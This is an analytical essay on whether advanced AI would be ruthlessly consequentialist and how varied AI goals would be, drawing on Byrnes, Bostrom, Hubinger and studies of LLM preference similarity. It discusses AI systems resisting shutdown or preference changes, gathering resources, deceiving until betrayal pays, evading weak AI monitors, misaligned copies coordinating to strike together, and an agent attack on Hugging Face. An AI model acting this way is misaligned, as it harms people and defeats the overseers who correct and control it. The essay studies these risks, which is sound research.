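If LLMs remain imitators, Byrnes expects someone to eventually replace them with a consequentialist design. If an LLM does get far beyond human knowledge, he thinks that will be because someone made it consequentialist. Either way, he expects the superintelligence to be ruthless unless researchers have invented new safety techniques by then.

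A commenter asked how he knew that there were only two ways, and another answered that no others have worked in decades of research. That may be right, but a system can combine the two. The chess program Allie became much stronger when its designers added search to what it had learned from human games. This shows that competence needn't come entirely from one source. It isn't evidence that a similar mixture would behave well as the head of a company, because chess leaves no room for threats or fraud.

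Step 2 depends partly on the sealed-box argument, and Byrnes adds an example. He says LLMs can imitate "Joe today" and Joe after a month of studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, but not the way Joe changes during that month. Byrnes thinks an LLM trained on the diaries of a thousand students would learn category theory and the usual misunderstandings of it, but not how to work out a field that nobody has invented.

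A commenter objected that this is a failure to imitate people well, not a limit of imitation itself. People invented writing, so a perfect imitation of people could invent things like writing. The objection is right in principle, but developers would need records that show people learning and discovering in enough detail for a network to pick up the process, and it isn't clear that such records exist.

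An AI could also be more capable than any person without meeting Byrnes's standard. For example, a company could run a million copies of a system only as good as one excellent engineer, each at many times human speed. Byrnes has in mind systems that could keep inventing new fields for centuries without help, and his second step is much more convincing for those systems.

In support of step 3, Byrnes calls RL and planning algorithms "ruthless-ifiers". For example, if designers penalise a system whenever they catch it lying, they teach it to avoid getting caught. He says anyone who worked with such algorithms before LLMs took over the field will remember them exploiting every loophole. People also plan for outcomes, but most aren't ruthless, which he attributes to innate social drives. So he doesn't think ruthlessness is inevitable, but he thinks nobody yet knows how to avoid it.

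### Mixed motives

Byrnes is also more hopeful than his post's title suggests. *Foom & Doom 2* distinguishes between caring about how things turn out and caring about what happens along the way. A woman who wants to be a good friend won't deceive her friend for a year, even if the friendship would be stronger at the end, and she can still use all her ingenuity to be a good friend. Byrnes expects a superintelligence to have some preferences about outcomes but thinks it could also have preferences about what happens along the way. He calls this combination "impure consequentialism" and considers three reasons it might not last.

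One is competition, since AIs that cared only about outcomes might defeat those with scruples. Byrnes replies that an AI with scruples could still be strong enough to stop any rival from appearing. The mathematician John von Neumann wasn't purely consequentialist, and Byrnes is confident that an AI equivalent to a million very fast copies of him could stop rivals in this way. This answer depends on one AI taking control first, so it won't reassure anyone who hopes for a world of many AIs.

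The system's preferences about outcomes might also override its other preferences when it reflects on them. Byrnes finds this unconvincing, because a system has no reason to optimise anything except what it wants. The problem is harder when the AI builds a successor. An AI that wants more people to be alive has a good reason to build successors that want the same, but an AI that objects only to doing the killing itself has no obvious reason to make its successor share that objection.

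The last reason is that training rewards results, so more training may select for systems that care only about the reward. Byrnes thinks this is a real danger with the usual kind of reward function, which scores only what a system visibly does. He believes the human brain uses a different kind of reward function to produce compassion, and he is trying to work out how. He therefore predicts ruthless systems unless someone solves that problem in time.

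### Could human-like goals survive more training?

Some of Byrnes's commenters think an LLM could become consequentialist and keep a decent character. One thought it more than 50% likely that training in good character, before and during later learning, would be enough. This commenter thinks people interpret new experiences through their existing values and notice when success at a smaller goal conflicts with them. For example, a saleswoman who learns how to meet her targets may stop when she realises she is misleading pensioners.

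Byrnes thinks later learning would dilute the character. Suppose an LLM starts with 10 trillion tokens of human text, then learns from another 10 trillion tokens of its own experience each year. Human text would make up half of its training material after one year, and a tenth after nine. The commenter would keep adding examples of good character. If these made up a tenth of each year's new material, they and the original text together would always make up at least a tenth of the total.

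However, a small share of the training data can have a large effect on an AI's goals, as the insecure-code experiments showed. A small amount of character training might be enough to keep an AI decent, though rewarding even a little cheating might undo that effect.

*Foom & Doom 2* describes a tradeoff in which RL on tasks with checkable answers makes an AI more competent but also makes more of its behaviour treacherous, meaning nice only until betrayal would benefit the AI. Byrnes's earlier illustration had 19 reliably nice samples for each treacherous one. If each round of training doubled the ratio of treacherous to nice, the treacherous share would rise from 5% to 63% in five rounds. If better-designed tasks cut the increase in the ratio to 10% a round, the share would reach only 8% after five rounds but 48% after thirty. Byrnes doesn't know whether the increase can be eliminated. The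 commenters hope, in effect, that character training could bring the ratio back down between rounds.

Byrnes is most sceptical about systems that learn without any human input, but developers can check and correct a system as it learns. He doubts that supervision by other AIs would help much. If an AI has spent six months planning a new company, a weaker AI that checks one decision in a thousand can't judge that decision without learning most of what led up to it, and the learning may change the supervisor too. This is a real difficulty, although human auditors do useful work without retracing all of a company's decisions. On balance, human-like goals have a reasonable chance of surviving in a system that people keep testing and correcting, and a much worse chance in one that learns from results for years on its own.

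### Different goals, similar conduct

How ruthless a system is depends on how it pursues its goal, and systems with unrelated goals could pursue them in the same way. Bostrom argues that a wide range of final goals would give an agent reason to survive, gather resources and keep the goal it has. This idea, which he calls instrumental convergence, is behind Byrnes's worry about LeCun's hungry robot. An agent wouldn't need an instinct for survival to have these aims. Bostrom compares them to filing a tax return, which most people do to avoid trouble and not because they have a drive to do it.

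One group of AI systems can have much more varied final goals than another and still behave much more alike at first. Ten superintelligent planners might have unrelated goals, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating digits of pi for ever. But all ten would need computer chips and electricity, and none could achieve its goal if someone switched it off, so they might well begin in the same way, by acquiring data centres and making themselves hard to stop. Ten LLM assistants that all have the same tendency to help their users would do more varied things from the start, such as booking flights, teaching Spanish and repairing code.

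Behaving alike wouldn't make the planners allies, since each wants the same chips for its own purpose. They might bargain, or they might fight.

The thesis has exceptions. An AI that only wants to deliver a cup of coffee in the next minute gains nothing from a data centre. Bostrom also describes cases in which an agent would have reason to change its own final goals. For example, it might adopt keeping its word as a final goal and let others verify this so that they would trust it in a deal. The mixed motives Byrnes describes would also weaken the effect, because an AI that cared about how it treated people while pursuing its goals would reject some of the most useful ways to gain power.

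For safety, the number of different goals a method could produce matters less than how many of them would give an AI a reason to take control. If a method could produce a thousand different goals, all long-term and indifferent to people, an AI with any one of them might cause much the same disaster.

### Measuring the spread

If p is the share of existing systems that have a given goal, the effective number of goals is

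exp(−Σ p ln p)

where the sum runs over all the goals. This is the number of equally common goals that would give the same amount of variety. Suppose that 80% of systems have one goal, 10% have another and 10% have a third. Then −Σ p ln p is 0.179 + 0.230 + 0.230 = 0.639, and the effective number is about 1.9. There are three goals, but the population is a little less varied than one divided equally between two. Ten goals with equal shares give exactly 10.

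The ten planners have an effective number of 10 if an observer counts their final goals, and 1 if the observer counts their opening moves. The result also depends on how finely the observer divides what they count. For example, "be helpful" could count as one goal or a thousand.

### How alike are today's models?

Nobody has a list of AI systems' goals, so researchers have compared what models say they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed 23 LLMs many pairs of these and asked which state of the world each model would prefer. They then fitted a utility, or strength of preference, to each outcome, so that the chance of choosing x over y was

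P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ² is how much that utility varies between answers, and Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model picks x about 84% of the time.

To compare two models, Mazeika and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of utilities point in exactly the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated:

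similarity = Σ u_i v_i / √(Σ u_i² × Σ v_i²)

If one model has utilities of 2, 1 and −1 and another has 1, 2 and −1, their similarity is 5/6, or about 0.83. More capable models, as measured by a broad knowledge exam, had more similar utilities. The models' preferences on 150 US policies also formed a tight group when compared with those of simulated politicians.

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models became more alike because they trained on overlapping data, but they didn't test this. Noise could explain part of the trend, because the weaker models had less definite preferences, and near-random answers won't resemble any other model's. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and they were asked to answer "A" or "B", which is much easier than acting on a preference.

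Only some of the values the models shared were reassuring. Larger models were generally strongly opposed to gaining power by coercion. They were also less willing than smaller models to have their preferences changed, as Bostrom's thesis would predict for systems with goals, although the researchers stress that this doesn't show models resisting such changes. GPT-4o implicitly valued one life in Japan as much as about ten in the United States. If many systems inherit values like that from the same data, comparing them won't reveal the problem.

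The likeness extends to what models write. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests from real users, 50 times each. They measured similarity by converting the answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning and comparing the lists. Answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average was 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success.

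Nearly all the answers to their best-known prompt, a request for a metaphor about time, seemed to be that time is a river or a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, tried a similar request on 15 newer models and got somewhat different results. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and a weaver in only 13.6%, along with dozens of rarer comparisons. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2. But 132 of the answers gave several metaphors, and among the 617 that gave just one, the effective number fell to 1.86. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

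Their more important criticism concerns the threshold of 0.8. Answers to the same request share a subject and a format, so they will look similar even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs with clearly different ideas passed the threshold. Jiang's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so the ideas in them probably are somewhat alike. Neither team compared the models with people, and if fifty people were asked for a metaphor about time, many of them might also choose a river. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the two groups more cautiously, only as regions that stand out in a plot.

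Models from different developers differ in some ways. Five of Schaeffer's 15 models produced most of the menus. Most of the capable models that Mazeika and colleagues tested had moved away from a preference for coercive power, but a few had kept it. They also retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in situations outside the training. So developers could give their models more varied values if they wanted to. Two people can also both call time a river and want very different things from life, so similar writing is weak evidence of similar goals.

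### Aligned or misaligned together

In 2020, before any of these measurements, Evan Hubinger predicted that advanced AI systems would be much alike, including in whether they were aligned, meaning whether they were trying to do what people want. He argued that training a powerful system would cost far more than running it, so its owner would run many copies. Most other organisations would buy access instead of training their own. Those that did train their own would stay close to the method that had worked, because a failed training run would be so expensive. The first systems would then help build their successors, which would tend to share their faults or virtues. Less careful groups would eventually be able to build an equally powerful system, but by then the leaders would probably be well ahead.

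Hubinger concluded that aligned and misaligned systems are unlikely to exist side by side. Misaligned copies could easily cooperate and all wait for the best moment to act, so people might get no warning. The outcome would depend on whether the first advanced system was safe.

Suppose that ten companies each have a 10% chance of building a misaligned system. If their chances are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one system is misaligned, but only one chance in ten billion that all of them are. If all ten companies build on the same base model, and that model's alignment determines whether their systems are aligned, there is a 10% chance that all ten are misaligned and a 90% chance that none is. Variety is therefore safer if nine aligned systems can contain a misaligned one, but more dangerous if a single misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe.

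One critic replied that companies will share algorithms but fine-tune their systems on different data, and that alignment may depend on the fine-tuning. Hubinger answered that once a system is general enough, fine-tuning only directs it to a task. The insecure-code experiments have since supported the critic. But the same effect appeared in several model families, which suggests that models from different companies can share a weakness, and that fits Hubinger's view better.

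The critic also doubted that similar systems would cooperate, since even identical systems can conflict if they work for different owners. The attack on Hugging Face is a mixed case, because many of OpenAI's agents readily worked together but about 500 others that had been exchanging messages did not join in. The agents also acted early enough for people to notice and respond. But there is no sign that they had been hiding a long-term plan, so the incident doesn't test Hubinger's prediction about systems that wait.

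### Four cases

How much a new kind of system would change the variety of AI goals depends mainly on whether it still learns from human data and how many groups can build it.

| | Few builders | Many builders |
|---|---|---|
| Human data kept | Mostly human-like goals, small spread | Mostly human-like goals, larger spread |
| Human data dropped | Stranger goals possible, small spread | Stranger goals possible, spread depends on copying |

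If AI systems still learned from human data and few companies built them, the world would be much as it is now, with a handful of companies running huge numbers of copies of similar models. Most of these would probably behave like decent people, but they would have the same blind spots, and a fault in a widely used base model could appear at once in every system built on it. A new network design would change little if it learned from the same text.

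If many groups built AI from human data, its goals would be more varied, though mostly in familiar ways. Thousands of groups could fine-tune their own models, and some would do it badly or with bad intentions. The results could include models that act like fraudsters or fanatics, as well as kind assistants. People have long experience with such characters, but not with ones that can copy themselves.

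If a few companies stopped using human data, the range of possible AI goals would widen, but the goals of the systems actually built would still vary little. One company might write a reward function, train a single system with it and run a million copies. All the copies would start with the same goal, which could be one that no person has ever had. If the company got the goal wrong, there might be no independent system of similar ability to notice or resist. Continual learning could make the copies' goals diverge later, but a copy whose goal gave it reason to protect that goal might try to prevent this.

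Goals could vary most if many groups built systems without human data, but shared code or one dominant system could prevent that variety. If Byrnes is right about how little computing power a brain-like system would need, tens of thousands of groups could build one. Each could choose its own reward function, and even groups that chose the same one could end up with different goals. But most small groups start from published code, and if one reward function became the standard, the effective number of goals could be close to 1. The first system to become powerful might also prevent the others from being built, as Byrnes expects, which would leave a single goal.

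A company could also gradually reduce its use of human data until it had effectively dropped it, without announcing a new paradigm. Each new version of its model might do more RL and learn more from its own experience, while human text shaped it less. Competitors would have good reason to copy any version that sold well. The range of goals across releases would then widen over time, while the systems in use at any one time remained as alike as they are today.
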